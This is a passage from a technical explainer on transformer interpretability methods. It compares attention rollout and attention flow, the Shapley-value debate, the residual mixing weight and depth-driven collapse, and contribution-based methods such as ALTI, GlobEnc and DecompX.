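Attention flow uses the same graph as rollout. Each position after each layer is a node, and each entry of $\hat{A}^l$ is the capacity of an edge between two nodes. A flow sends an amount $f(u,v)$ along the edge from node $u$ to node $v$, subject to two rules. The amount can't exceed the capacity $c(u,v)$ of the edge, and every node between the start and the end must pass on exactly what it receives. With output position $i$ as the start $s$ and input token $j$ as the end, the attention flow is the largest total that satisfies both rules:

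$$F_{ij} = \max_{f} \sum_{k} f(s,k) \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le f(u,v) \le c(u,v)$$

The flow runs from the output back to the input, but reversing every edge would give the same maximum.

A path can carry no more flow than the smallest capacity among its edges. In the two-layer example, the paths from CLS to any one input token share no edges, so the maximum flow to that token is the sum of these smallest capacities.

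| Position after layer 1 | Capacity from CLS in layer 2 | Path to "key" | Path to "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0.05 | min(0.05, 1) = 0.05 | min(0.05, 0) = 0 |
| "cabinets" | 0.40 | min(0.40, 0.4) = 0.40 | min(0.40, 0.6) = 0.40 |
| CLS | 0.55 | min(0.55, 0.1) = 0.10 | min(0.55, 0.1) = 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The CLS input token gets min(0.55, 0.8) = 0.55, so the flows are (0.55, 0.50, 0.55). With three or more layers, paths can share edges, and adding their separate limits could exceed a shared edge's capacity. The calculation then needs a maximum-flow algorithm.

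Flow ranks "key" above "cabinets", while rollout ranks them the other way round. They differ because of how they treat the 0.40 that CLS can draw from the position of "cabinets". Rollout divides it between the two words, giving 0.16 to "key" and 0.24 to "cabinets". Flow scores each word separately, so the whole 0.40 can count towards each. The words also tie on the path through CLS, so the direct path of 0.05 puts "key" ahead.

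The flows sum to 1.6 rather than 1 because attention flow scores each token separately. Each flow is an upper limit, and it is never smaller than the token's rollout score, because the amounts that rollout sends along each edge always fit within that edge's capacity. The absolute size of a flow means little. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, advise comparing flows only between tokens in the same layer of the same model.

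Flow tends to spread its scores over a group of well-attended tokens, while rollout produces sharper differences. Abnar and Zuidema preferred flow for this reason. Both methods rely on rough approximations, and Abnar notes that multiplying the weights exaggerates the differences between tokens, which can introduce errors.

### Computing cost

For $L$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a running time on the order of $L n^2$ for rollout and $L^2 n^4$ for flow. The rollout figure applies to one output position, since each layer then requires multiplying only a single row by a matrix. Doubling a text's length makes rollout take about four times as long and flow up to sixteen times as long. Flow also needs a separate calculation for each input token.

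Faster maximum-flow algorithms have appeared since then. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) list one from 2023 whose running time is almost proportional to the number of edges, about $L n^2$, but they used an older algorithm for their own measurements. On the sentence "although this dog is not cute, it is very smart", raw attention took 0.123 seconds, rollout 0.154 and flow 2.301.

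A couple of seconds is acceptable for one sentence, but the computation time has kept attention flow out of larger comparisons. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments for this reason, and *AtMan* (2023) describes it as too computationally demanding for large language models. Metzger and colleagues suggest shrinking the graph by merging layers or grouping tokens, though this loses some accuracy.

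### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's payoff among its members. Members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the payoff rises when they join. A member's Shapley value is this credit averaged over every possible order of joining. The values sum to the total payoff, a member who never changes the payoff gets zero, and two members who always add the same amount get equal values. These guarantees have made Shapley values popular for explaining machine-learning models.

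Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has the same guarantees. In their game, the players are the tokens in one layer, and a group's payoff is the flow through its members. They reasoned that tokens in one layer have no links to each other, so blocking one does not affect the flow through the rest. Each token would then add the same amount regardless of the order in which tokens join the group, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

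Metzger and colleagues showed that this reasoning fails because tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network. In their counterexample, two tokens can each send a flow of 0.5 to a node that can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone produces a total flow of 0.5, and adding the other does not increase it.

The same thing happens in the three-token example. "Key" alone allows a flow of 0.55 and "cabinets" alone 0.50, but together they allow only 0.65, because both depend on the 0.40 that passes through the position of "cabinets". Recalculating the maximum flow for every group and averaging over the six orders in which the tokens can join gives Shapley values of 0.30 for "key", 0.25 for "cabinets" and 0.45 for CLS. These sum to 1, whereas the attention flows are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.55.

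The proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoids recalculation by computing one flow for all the tokens together and reading off each token's part. But Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out that many flows can reach the same maximum. In the example, the three tokens together allow a flow of 1, and the part that goes to "key" can be anything from 0.05 to 0.55 without changing the total. A token's score then depends on which solution the algorithm returns. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same graph in two equivalent ways, the scores differed for every sentence they tried.

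They fix this by adding a penalty that grows as the flow on any edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity. This leaves a single best flow, and they prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the original method, and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. This also gives well-defined Shapley values, because the size of each token's maximum flow is unique even when the flow can be routed in several ways.

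Both repairs define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores, which Metzger and colleagues acknowledge makes their own result trivial. Any list of numbers, including rollout scores, is a list of Shapley values if the payoff is their sum. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had argued that raw attention weights and rollout can't be Shapley values, but they assumed a payoff based on the outgoing attention of a group's members.

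The Shapley guarantees apply to flow through a graph of attention weights, which may differ from what drives the prediction, so the Shapley label is not evidence of faithfulness. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link to confidence is doubtful, because the total flow from a single output position is 1 whatever the model predicts.

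### The original test

Abnar and Zuidema applied the same blank-out test to rollout and flow as to raw attention, using their six-layer encoder and 2,000 test sentences. The table gives the average correlations for CLS at each layer.

| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
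| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agreed with the blank-out scores far better than raw attention did. But raw attention reached 0.69 in the first layer, so combining all six layers gained only 0.02 over using the first layer alone. The pattern was similar when the comparison was with gradients instead. Raw attention reached 0.53 in the first layer and 0.46 in the last, while rollout reached 0.54 and flow 0.61 in the last layer.

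In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the identity matrix, which raises the weight of CLS on itself to at least one half and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column therefore seems to come from moving CLS to the top of the ranking. The weight of CLS on itself tends to shrink as layers accumulate, so part of rollout's later improvement may also come from a change in the rank of CLS.

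Blank-out scores are also an imperfect standard. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe a case in which two tokens carry the same crucial information and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both score zero.

The methods did much worse on DistilBERT, which Abnar and Zuidema tested on 100 sentences from a sentiment dataset. Every correlation with gradients they reported was below 0.15, regardless of method or layer. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and they typically varied by about 0.2 across sentences. The strong result came from a small network trained on one grammatical task and didn't carry over to this pretrained language model.

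Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how a 24-layer BERT fills in missing pronouns. In "Mary convinced John of [blank] love", the model gave "her" the higher probability, which suggests that it linked the pronoun to Mary. Flow gave more weight to "Mary", while rollout and the last layer's raw attention gave more to "John". In "The author talked to Sara about [blank] book", the model gave "his" the higher probability, and both rollout and flow gave more weight to "author". These examples compare the scores with what a reader would expect, so they test plausibility more than faithfulness.

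In a contrary example from Metzger and colleagues, a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, gave "John is a good killer" an 89% probability of being negative. Adding a smiling emoji cut this to 10% and made "positive" the most likely answer, but attention flow still ranked "killer" as the most important word and gave the emoji a low score. When the researchers computed the flow for each head separately, in some heads all of it went to the emoji, so averaging the heads had hidden the token that changed the answer.

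Chefer and colleagues objected that the 2020 study compared its new methods only with raw attention and used no benchmark whose answers were independent of the model. Such benchmarks, for example passages marked by people, mostly measure how plausible an explanation seems, but the study did lack a comparison with stronger methods.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht later ran a broader comparison on BERT models fine-tuned for five text-classification datasets. They masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, from 10% to 90% of the text, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. A larger fall is a better score. On short film reviews, the fall was 0.348 for raw attention, 0.322 for rollout and 0.371 for flow. Rollout did worse than raw attention, and flow did better, on four of the five datasets. The exception was IMDB, a dataset of longer film reviews, where rollout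 scored highest of the three and flow lowest. A version of flow that multiplies attention weights by their gradients beat all three methods on every dataset.

### Applying the methods to decoders

Abnar and Zuidema warned of a bias towards the first tokens in decoders. This bias appears even when each token gives equal weight to itself and every earlier token. In a decoder with three tokens and two layers, rollout at the third position would then give 0.32 to the first token, 0.24 to the second and 0.44 to the third. The first token scores higher than the second only because it has more paths to the output. Abnar and Zuidema advised users to correct for how many positions each token can attend to before applying either method.

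Metzger and colleagues adapted attention flow to decoders by rescaling the results, aiming for all tokens to score the same if all attention weights were equal. In GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a dialogue model, the first token still contributed most to the flow regardless of the text. They suggested that DialoGPT had learned this from the short Reddit conversations in its training data. That would not explain the result in GPT-2, and attention sinks are a more likely cause in both models. Correcting for the number of paths does not remove the effect of a sink, because the model does assign large attention weights to it.

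*AtMan* reports a different distortion in a decoder that processes images and text. The study added the target text to the prompt and collected rollout scores from those positions. Large artifacts appeared at the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, this version of rollout had an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention inside the model and measures the effect on the output.

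## The weight given to the residual path, and what depth does to rollout

Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight. Abnar and Zuidema took these weights from the algebra of the residual connection rather than from measurement, but in a real layer the attention output can have a much larger or smaller norm than the vector it is added to.

A more general version gives each layer $l$ its own mixing weight $\lambda_l$:

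$$\hat{A}^{l} = \lambda_l\,\bar{A}^{l} + (1-\lambda_l)\,I$$

The half-half rule is still common. For example, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer, an image model that treats patches of a picture as tokens, and describes rollout as a closer readout of the network's routing than gradient-based methods. However, rollout takes only the attention weights from the network, while the rule itself sets the value of one half.

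### How much attention contributes in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the balance in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They split each position's vector after the attention step into a part $c_i$ that came from other tokens and a part $s_i$ that came from the token itself, either through the residual connection or through attention to its own position. The split takes the layer's normalization into account. Their mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

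$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert s_i \rVert}$$

In BERT-base, which has 12 layers, the ratio averaged 18.8%, compared with 48.6% under the half-half rule. The ratio is slightly lower than λ because it counts a position's attention to itself as part of the token's own share. The 48.6% figure implies that this attention was only about 3% of the total, so 18.8% corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.2.

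One objection is that the residual path also carries context. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that from the second layer on, tokens attend to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. The vector on the residual path has been through the same layers, so a ratio of 18.8% in layer 8 doesn't mean that the other 81.2% of the vector is about the position's own word.

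This is a good reason not to read one layer's ratio as a total, but it doesn't justify keeping λ at one half, because rollout's matrix product already counts the lower-layer mixing that the residual path carries. The effect of even a small λ compounds across layers. If other tokens supply 18.8% in each of 12 layers, only about 8% of the final vector comes from information that never left its position. At 48.6% per layer, that share falls to 0.03%.

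Using gradients, Brunner and colleagues measured a token's own share at 10.7% after BERT's last layer, which is closer to the first figure. But they measured 30.6% after the first layer, far below the 81% that the mixing ratio suggests. The two methods measure different things, so the match at the last layer may be partly coincidence.

### What λ does in a small example

The effect of λ is easy to see in the three-token decoder from the previous section, where each token attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The attention matrix is the same in every layer:

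$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

With two layers, information can reach the last position through zero, one or two attention steps. These have total weights of $(1-\lambda)^2$, $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ and $\lambda^2$. The last token's rollout is therefore

$$(1-\lambda)^2\,(0,\,0,\,1) + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \lambda^2\left(\tfrac{11}{18},\,\tfrac{5}{18},\,\tfrac{2}{18}\right)$$

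At λ = 0.1, the first term alone puts 0.81 on the last token. For larger cases, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives an exact formula for uniform causal attention with the same λ in every layer. For $n$ tokens and $T$ layers, it simplifies to

$$R_{nj} = \binom{n-1}{j-1} \sum_{m=j}^{n} (-1)^{m-j} \binom{n-j}{m-j} \left(1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{m}\right)^{T}$$

The table applies it to the three-token example. Each entry lists the last position's rollout scores for the first, second and third tokens.

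| λ | 2 layers | 12 layers | 36 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.611, 0.278, 0.111) | (1.000, 0.000, 0.000) | (1.000, 0.000, 0.000) |
| 0.5 | (0.319, 0.236, 0.444) | (0.944, 0.048, 0.008) | (1.000, 0.000, 0.000) |
| 0.1 | (0.066, 0.063, 0.871) | (0.356, 0.207, 0.437) | (0.768, 0.149, 0.083) |

With two layers, λ determines whether the first or the last token scores highest, even though the attention weights are the same. With 36 layers, the first token scores highest in every row, and at λ = 0.5 it receives almost all of the total score. No token in this example attracts special attention, so attention sinks do not cause this result.

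### Why attention-only rollout collapses

Wu and colleagues prove that this happens under conditions much more general than uniform attention. They study a decoder with one head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward networks, which corresponds to λ = 1. As the number of layers grows, the rollout score of the first token approaches 1 at every position.

The proof assumes that the query and key matrices, and the running product of the value matrices, stay below a fixed size in all layers. Attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so the softmax gives every visible token a weight of at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ in every layer.

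Consider how much of token $j$ can reach a later position. In each layer, that position gives at least $\varepsilon$ to each of the $j-1$ tokens before $j$. The causal mask prevents those tokens from holding any information from $j$, so this part of the attention brings in nothing from it. Each layer therefore reduces the largest possible score for $j$ by a factor of at least $1-(j-1)\varepsilon$, and for some constant $C$ the score after $T$ layers is at most

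$$R_{ij} \le C\left(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\right)^{T}$$

Each token's rollout weight on its own position shrinks toward zero as depth increases, except for the first token, which can attend only to itself and so keeps all its weight.

With a sliding-window mask, where each token sees only a fixed number of preceding tokens, the weight still collapses onto the first token, but more slowly. If every token can see a prefix of $K$ tokens, the weight ends up spread over all $K$ of them.

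Some models also favor nearby tokens. ALiBi, a position-encoding method, subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance, so distant tokens score lower in a single layer. Adding layers gradually overcomes this preference. Wu and colleagues find that across $T$ layers, the highest rollout score falls on a token about $T/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With $m = 0.8$, which they use in their experiments, that is about 8 positions back after 10 layers and 29 after 36.

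They also trained small attention-only networks to find a label in a list of eight item-label pairs. The correct pair was equally likely to be in any position. The deeper networks favored earlier pairs more strongly, so in these networks the bias affected answers as well as rollout scores. But large pretrained models remain sensitive to recent tokens, which an attention-only theory can't explain.

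### What the residual path changes

In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues restore the residual path with a separate λ for each layer. Under assumptions similar to those of Wu's team, they prove that as the number of layers grows without limit, the outcome depends on the sum of the λ values.

If the sum is finite, every token keeps some weight on itself:

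$$R_{ii} \ge \prod_{l=1}^{\infty}\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)\lambda_l\right) > 0$$

If the sum is infinite, all weight moves to the first token. For any later token $j$,

$$R_{ij} \le \exp\left(-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_{l=1}^{T}\lambda_l\right)$$

Any fixed λ above zero has an infinite sum over layers, so both standard rollout and rollout with λ = 0.1 collapse, and the residual connection only delays this. Even a λ that shrinks towards zero may not prevent collapse. In the three-token example, if λ follows the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is infinite and the last token's weight on itself falls to zero. If λ follows 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum is 1 and this weight never drops below about 0.47.

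The second result needs the minimum attention weight $\varepsilon$. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a two-token network with λ = 1 in which the second token's attention to the first halves with each layer. Total mixing is infinite, but the second token keeps part of its weight no matter how many layers are added.

In practice, $\varepsilon$ can also be too small for the bound to be useful. If attention scores at a position can differ by up to 10 in a text of 256 tokens, the proof guarantees a minimum weight of only about 0.0000002. For a 36-layer network with λ = 1, the theorem then allows the last token to keep more than 99% of its weight. The theorem shows that collapse depends on total attention mixing, but it does not usefully estimate how close a real model comes to collapse.

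At ordinary depths, competing effects determine where rollout weight falls. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that each added layer moves the weight towards the start of the text, while a smaller λ or a position encoding that favors nearby tokens moves it towards the end. These results assume that later positions attend no earlier in the text than earlier positions do, which was very nearly true of the averaged matrices the researchers used for real models.

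The combination often produces a U-shaped profile, with high scores at both ends and low ones in the middle, as in the 12-layer entry for λ = 0.1 above. But Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token counterexample in which the middle token scores highest. The U shape resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make less use of information in the middle of a long text. That effect concerns task performance, however, and they leave the link to future work.

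Chowdhury objects that λ values measured in trained models can't show that the U shape comes from the architecture, since training may have produced them. Chowdhury therefore tested a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights, where attention is close to uniform. The last position's sensitivity to each of 2,048 input positions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory's predictions. Removing the model's position encoding made almost no difference.

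In a trained version of the same model, influence kept the overall U shape but also had sharp spikes. When the input joined excerpts from different documents, the spikes fell at the boundaries between excerpts. Position alone therefore explains the broad shape of influence in this model, but not how influence varies with the content of a particular text.

### When all rows become nearly equal

In an encoder, tokens can attend in both directions, so the first token has no special role. Depth still makes the rows of the rollout matrix alike. Every output position then gets nearly the same scores, and rollout can no longer show that different positions drew on different inputs. Collapse onto the first token in a decoder is a special case of this. The first row of a decoder's rollout is always (1, 0, 0, ...), so if all rows become equal, they must equal that one.

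Biccari and colleagues measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool from probability theory:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j \left|R_{ij}-R_{kj}\right|$$

It is 0 when all rows are equal and 1 when some two rows have no token in common. They prove that the absolute differences between any row and the average row add up to less than $2\kappa$. For a single half-half layer,

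$$\kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{2}(I+\bar{A})\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\kappa(\bar{A})\right)$$

Multiplying these limits across layers gives an upper limit for the whole rollout. The identity matrix also restricts how fast the rows can converge, because a layer that weights attention and the identity equally can't reduce the differences between rows by much more than half.

They tested this on the age-prediction transformers, which have 3 to 20 layers and take 72 variables as tokens. The table shows some of their rollout results, averaged over the test data. The last column gives the value that uniform attention would produce, which is $2^{-L}$ for $L$ layers.

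| Layers | Measured κ | κ with uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

The rows converged almost as quickly as they would have if the models had learned no attention pattern. Much of the speed therefore seems to come from setting λ to one half. With uniform attention and λ = 0.1, κ would still be 0.12 after 20 layers. The models' accuracy hardly changed with depth, so the loss of detail in the rollout matrix did not reflect a loss of ability.

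The common row still depends on training. Its total absolute difference from equal scores was 0.13 to 0.16 in trained models, compared with about 0.02 in models with random weights. But an uneven row can rank the variables incorrectly. Rollout agreed only weakly with gradient-based attributions at every depth, with a rank correlation close to zero across all 72 variables.

The two methods' six highest-ranked variables still overlapped by 50% to 78% on average, depending on depth, compared with about 8% by chance. These results come from one medical dataset with three training runs per depth. Biccari and colleagues used only the half-half rule, so they didn't test whether a different λ would improve the ranking.

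### Measuring λ in a running model

Herasimchyk and colleagues replace the fixed one half with a value measured in each layer. Let $X$ be the vectors entering the attention step and $U$ the attention output that the layer adds to them. The mixing weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert X+U\rVert + \lVert U\rVert - \lVert X\rVert}{2\,\lVert X+U\rVert}$$

This is a Shapley value for a game with two players, the residual path and attention, in which the payoff is the length of the combined vector. Attention's share is the average of its own length and the length it adds to $X$, divided by the total length.

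Suppose $X$ has length 10 and $U$ has length 2. λ is 0.17 if they point in the same direction and 0.11 if they are at right angles. If they point in opposite directions, λ is 0 because attention shortens the vector. This is a limitation, since attention still changed the vector by a fifth.

The calculation combines the vectors of all positions into one length, so each layer gets a single λ for a given text. A position with an exceptionally long vector, such as the first position in GPT-2, can therefore strongly affect the λ used for every other position.

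### A test on ten language models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested the method on ten pretrained decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters, using three text datasets for each model (FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Wikipedia). On FineWeb-Edu, they averaged over 1,000 passages of 256 tokens each.

For each passage, they measured how strongly the probability of the model's predicted next token responded to small changes in the embedding at each position. They averaged these measurements over passages and rescaled them to sum to 1, which gave a profile of influence by position. They then computed three rollout profiles for the last position, using λ = 1, λ = 0.5 and the measured λ values.

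To build these profiles, they averaged λ and the attention matrix in each layer over the passages, then multiplied the layers together. Because λ and attention both vary with the text, averaging first could have distorted the result, but it changed the profiles by less than 0.007, on the scale used below, compared with computing a separate rollout for each passage.

That scale is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance weight must move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. If all the weight had to move from the first token to the last, the distance would be 1. The table shows the distances from measured influence on FineWeb-Edu.

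| Model | Parameters | Layers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW | 7B | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| MPT | 7B | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| MPT | 30B | 48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM | 7.1B | 30 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| BLOOM | 176B | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 28 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 64 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
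| Qwen3 | 8B | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 36 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Measured λ gave the closest profile in all 30 settings, with a mean distance of 0.09, compared with 0.60 for the half-half rule and 0.62 for attention-only rollout. In the four models with 48 or more layers, the half-half rule did no better than leaving out the residual path. This is expected mathematically, because at that depth a λ of one half moves nearly all the weight to the start of the text.

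The result held when the researchers measured influence by blanking out one token at a time instead of using gradients. The mean distances were then 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06, so part of the remaining error may come from the measurements.

The size of measured λ's advantage depends on the length of the text. On Wikipedia passages of 2,048 tokens, the half-half rule nearly matched measured λ in some of the shallower models. For the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, the rule's distance was 0.15, against 0.14 for measured λ. The gap remained large in the Qwen and SmolLM models, where the rule's distances were 0.55 to 0.74, against 0.04 to 0.12 for measured λ.

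The distance also depends on how λ is measured. A simpler formula divides the length of the attention output by the sum of the lengths of the attention output and the residual vectors. With this formula, the mean distance on FineWeb-Edu was 0.24, still far below the half-half rule's 0.60. The distance was 0.48 for the largest Qwen2.5 model, four times the Shapley formula's, and 0.04 for the smaller BLOOM, a third of the Shapley formula's.

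Herasimchyk and colleagues also used rollout to predict the effect of an intervention. In six of the models, they multiplied every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 and measured how influence shifted at the first 26 and last 26 positions. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the measured shifts were too small to distinguish from zero.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. In Qwen3-8B, scaling attention by 0.8 should have raised the share of influence at the last 26 positions by 7.0 percentage points, but raised it by 2.3. The prediction kept the original attention matrices, but in the running model a change in one layer alters the attention weights and vectors in later layers.

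These tests concern average influence by position, so they don't show that rollout can find the important words in a particular text. For the Falcon, MPT and BLOOM models, which use ALiBi, the researchers removed the text's effect on attention and kept only the causal mask and the distance penalties. Swapping "key" and "cabinets" would therefore leave the score at each position the same, apart from any change in λ. The close match for these models shows that position and mixing explain much of the average profile.

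The Qwen and SmolLM models needed a different approach because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Removing the content would therefore also remove positional information. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead replaced each attention weight with an estimate of how much one token's vector contributes to another's attention output, adapting a score from Ferrando and colleagues. Unlike standard rollout, this estimate includes the value and output matrices.

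All three versions of rollout used these same substitute matrices, so the comparison isolates the effect of λ. But none of the 30 settings tested rollout on a model's own attention weights. For the rotary models, the low distances reflect both a measured λ and a better estimate of what each head moves, and the experiments do not show how well rollout would work with a measured λ and raw attention maps.

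## Rollout over measured contributions instead of attention weights

A measured mixing weight corrects only one of rollout's assumptions. The calculation still leaves out what each head does to the vectors it moves. Several methods therefore replace the attention weights with a measure of what each token added to a vector. Most keep rollout's graph and matrix product but differ in how much of the layer they include.

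### The length of what a token contributes

A head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues scored each token by the length (Euclidean norm) of its vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\rVert \quad \text{with} \quad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $b_V$ is a constant that BERT adds to every value vector. For a layer with several heads, the vectors from one token are added together before measuring the length:

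$$t_{ij} = \sum_{h} a_{ij}^{h}\, f^{h}(x_j)$$

The order matters because two heads that write opposite vectors from the same token then cancel, as they do in the real network.

On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT gave large attention weights to its separator token, but the vectors $f(x)$ from that token were short. The rank correlation between the weight on a separator and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also tended to have short vectors, which limited their influence in a way that an attention map would not show. The correlation between a word's rarity and this length was 0.75, while rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight.

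### ALTI

The norm score covers only the attention output. BERT then adds the residual vector and normalizes the sum. The follow-up study by Kobayashi's team, which measured BERT's mixing ratio, showed how to split this result among the tokens too. Let $u_{ij}$ be $t_{ij}$, plus the residual vector $x_i$ if $j = i$, and let $u_i$ be the full sum. Token $j$'s part of the normalized vector is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij} - m(u_{ij})}{s(u_i)} \odot \gamma$$

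where $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ is the learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Normalization is not linear, because the standard deviation depends on every token's contribution. Holding $s(u_i)$ at its value from the actual run makes the rest linear, so the parts add up to the normalized vector $y_i$, apart from learned constants.

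ALTI, the method that Ferrando and colleagues introduced in their 2022 paper on context mixing, uses these parts but scores them by their distance from $y_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik}\rVert_1\right)}$$

The subscript 1 means that lengths and distances are sums of absolute values. A part close to $y_i$ gets a high score, and a part further from $y_i$ than the zero vector gets a score of 0. The scores at each position sum to 1, and $c_{ii}$ already includes the residual connection, so ALTI needs no separate λ. Rollout becomes the product $C^{L} C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$.

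Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for not using the Euclidean norm. It ignores direction, although the parts can point in very different directions. It also squares each entry, so a few dimensions with unusually large values can dominate the score.

Suppose a head gives "key" and "cabinets" a weight of 0.5 each. This example leaves out the residual connection and normalization to isolate the scoring rule. The output is the sum of the two weighted vectors, (3, 3).

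| Token | Attention weight | $f(x)$ | Weighted vector | Length | Share by norm | ALTI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0.5 | (12, 4) | (6, 2) | 6.3 | 67% | 100% |
| "cabinets" | 0.5 | (−6, 2) | (−3, 1) | 3.2 | 33% | 0% |

The output has length 6 under ALTI's measure. The vector from "key" is at distance 4 from the output, so "key" scores 6 − 4 = 2. The vector from "cabinets" is at distance 8, which is more than 6, so "cabinets" scores zero. But "cabinets" did affect the output, since the sum would be (6, 2) without its vector. ALTI counts only contributions that bring the sum closer to its final value, so it can miss a token that moves the sum away from that value. The norm score includes that token but doesn't show that it opposed the result.

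The two rules can also rank tokens differently. If three tokens contribute −5, 4 and 4 to a vector with a single entry, the first has the largest norm but an ALTI score of zero.

Across ten BERT models trained from different random starting weights, ALTI's rankings agreed more than those of gradient-based methods. Ferrando and colleagues regard this as a sign of robustness. But the 2019 dispute over attention showed that such models may reach the same answers by different computations, so agreement between their explanations is weak evidence of faithfulness.

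### GlobEnc

After the attention step, a BERT layer applies the feed-forward network, adds its output to $y_i$ and normalizes again. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, added this second normalization to the norm-based score. With $w_i = y_i + \mathrm{FFN}(y_i)$ and $\gamma'$ for the second learned scale, the contribution of token $j$ is

$$E_{ij} = \frac{T_{ij} - m(T_{ij})}{s(w_i)} \odot \gamma'$$

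GlobEnc takes the Euclidean norm of each $E_{ij}$ and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. It leaves out the feed-forward network's own output because the network's nonlinear function prevents a simple split of that output. The feed-forward network affects the score only through the standard deviation $s(w_i)$.

Including more of the layer did not always help. Modarressi and colleagues compared each version with gradient-based scores for a BERT sentiment classifier. Norms that included the residual connection had a rank correlation of 0.73 with those scores. Adding only the first normalization reduced the correlation to −0.21, while adding both raised it to 0.77. Standard rollout had a correlation of −0.24.

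The researchers traced the drop to a few dimensions with extreme learned scales. These extremes tended to run in opposite directions in the two normalizations, so the researchers suggest that the second partly undoes the first. The scoring rule may also matter, since the results hardly changed when Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalization to ALTI.

### DecompX

All the methods so far reduce each contribution to one number before moving to the next layer, which discards information. Suppose a position holds (4, 0) from "key" and (0, 4) from "cabinets", and a head in the next layer reads only the first entry. Everything the head reads comes from "key", but a rollout that stores only the shares would credit both words equally.

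*DecompX* (2023), by Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, avoids this by carrying the vectors themselves through the network. At each position it keeps a separate vector $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ for each input token $k$, and these add up to the position's actual vector $x_i$. Leaving out constants, an attention step turns them into

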